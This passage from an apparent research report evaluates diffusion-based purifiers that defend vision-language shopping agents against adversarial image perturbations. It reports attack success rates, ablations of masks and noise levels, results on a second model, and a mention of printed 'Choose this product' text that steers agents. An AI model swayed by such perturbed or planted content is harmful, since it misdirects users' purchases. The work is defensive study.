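With 60 pages, each page is worth 1.7 points. All three purifiers are clearly ahead of the low-compute filters, JPEG and Gaussian noise, because the intervals are far apart. The difference between the two versions of DC is also too large to be chance. But four-step DC leads uniform noise by only four pages, which could easily be chance.

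These intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of pages but not from the strength of the attack. The purifiers' figures are upper bounds because the attack missed some perturbations that work. In a convergence check on 20 pages, the researchers continued the attack to 180 steps and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.0% with uniform noise and from 97.5% to 95.0% with four-step DC.

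Both starting values are far above the averages for all 60 pages, so these may be pages where the attack had already failed. If they are typical of those pages, a longer attack would lower the 50.8% for uniform noise to about 43%. The check did not include the stronger version of DC, so its figure, the highest in the table, is among the least tested.

Another check, for gradient masking, used only ten pages. Four-step DC kept 70% accuracy at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. A larger budget should never help the defence, but the five-point rise between 16/255 and 24/255 is equivalent to only half a page. Ten pages are too few to detect moderate gradient masking or rule it out.

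Averaging over more random draws made little difference. Using eight draws per step at the end of the longer attack left accuracy unchanged for uniform noise and lowered it by 2.5 points for four-step DC. A stronger attack would therefore need a better way to search.

The unaware attacks steered the undefended shop agent to the wrong product on 43 of the 60 pages, so its accuracy was at most 28.3%. If all errors are equally bad, four-step DC makes up for the accuracy it loses on clean pages once about one page in twenty carries such an attack. For the adaptive attack, the threshold is about one page in ten.

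### Step 4: masks and estimated noise levels

In DC and SSNI, the input determines where or how strongly to purify. The researchers tested whether this helps by removing each component and comparing the result with purification at a fixed noise level.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under unaware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Four-step DC | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Four-step DC, no mask | 90.3% | 84.2% |
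| Four-step DC, whole page masked | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 90.5% | 56.7% |
| Uniform noise level of 0.175 | 90.5% | 75.0% |
| Uniform noise level of 0.048 | 91.5% | 33.3% |

Removing the mask lowered accuracy under attack by 3.3 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 9.2. On the 273 new pages, the difference was 1.6 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.0, so any benefit from the mask is small. This conflicts with the large advantage that Pei and colleagues found for DC on ImageNet, but they used an adaptive attack. The test without the mask used only unaware attacks, against which a uniform level of 0.2 already scored 85.0%, so the mask had little room to improve accuracy.

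The layout of the page may matter too. The mask covers 15% of the page while the five photos fill 30%, so at least half of the photo area gets only the weaker noise. Purifying only the photos lowered clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page. The agent relies on the photos that the purifier has to alter. When the researchers blanked the photo of the requested product, the undefended agent's accuracy fell to 21%, about the level of guessing.

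SSNI did 18.3 points worse than a uniform noise level with the same clean accuracy, and 17.9 points worse on the new pages, because its estimate hardly responds to the attack. On tiles over the altered photo, the average level was 0.078 before the attack, and the smooth perturbations raised it by less than 0.001. SSNI still did better than a uniform level of 0.048, its average over the attacked pages. It seems to give photos, altered or not, more noise than the plainer parts of a page.

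DiffCAP stopped adding noise too early. The researchers tried five versions of its stopping rule, including one that used the agent's own image encoder, and accuracy stayed between 28.3% and 35.0%. An image encoder's output can become stable while the perturbation is still effective.

Even the more successful purifiers left much of the perturbation in place. For the smooth patterns, a median of 91% of the energy remained in the photo after four-step DC, and 62% after uniform noise at 0.4. Wang and colleagues also found that purifiers rarely restore the original image, and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation. This may help explain why the adaptive attack could still find perturbations that worked.

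### The second model

The researchers repeated steps 1, 2 and 4 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and computed new perturbations for it. The results on shop pages were similar. Four-step DC kept 78.3% accuracy against the hardened perturbations, compared with 28.3% for the best matched filter. DC without its mask and a uniform level of 0.2 also scored 78.3%, while SSNI scored 30.0%.

Resizing lowered the second model's clean score on text by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than purifying tiles with four-step DC. The tiled version therefore lowered it by about 26 points, compared with 4.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B. SSNI and DiffCAP lowered the score by about two points or less. Tiles help both models, but a developer can't assume that a purifier that only slightly lowers one model's clean score will do the same for another, even within the same family.

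### Longer tasks, planted text and other photos

Each test ends after a single decision, but an agent that shops for a user goes through many screens. After a wrong choice, it might notice the mistake or base later decisions on it. Purification would also add its delay at every step.

The study covers perturbed pixels, not instructions that an attacker writes into a page. When Seip and Hein printed "Choose this product" on a photo, the four models they tested picked the product 35.5% of the time on average. A purifier that keeps text readable will probably keep such an instruction readable too.

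All the purifiers used the same diffusion model, which was trained on ImageNet, and the product photos also came from ImageNet. This match favours the purifiers, because one trained on unrelated images can protect far less, as Du and colleagues found with a purifier trained on food images. Before relying on these figures for shop pages, a developer should repeat the test with photos from the shop.
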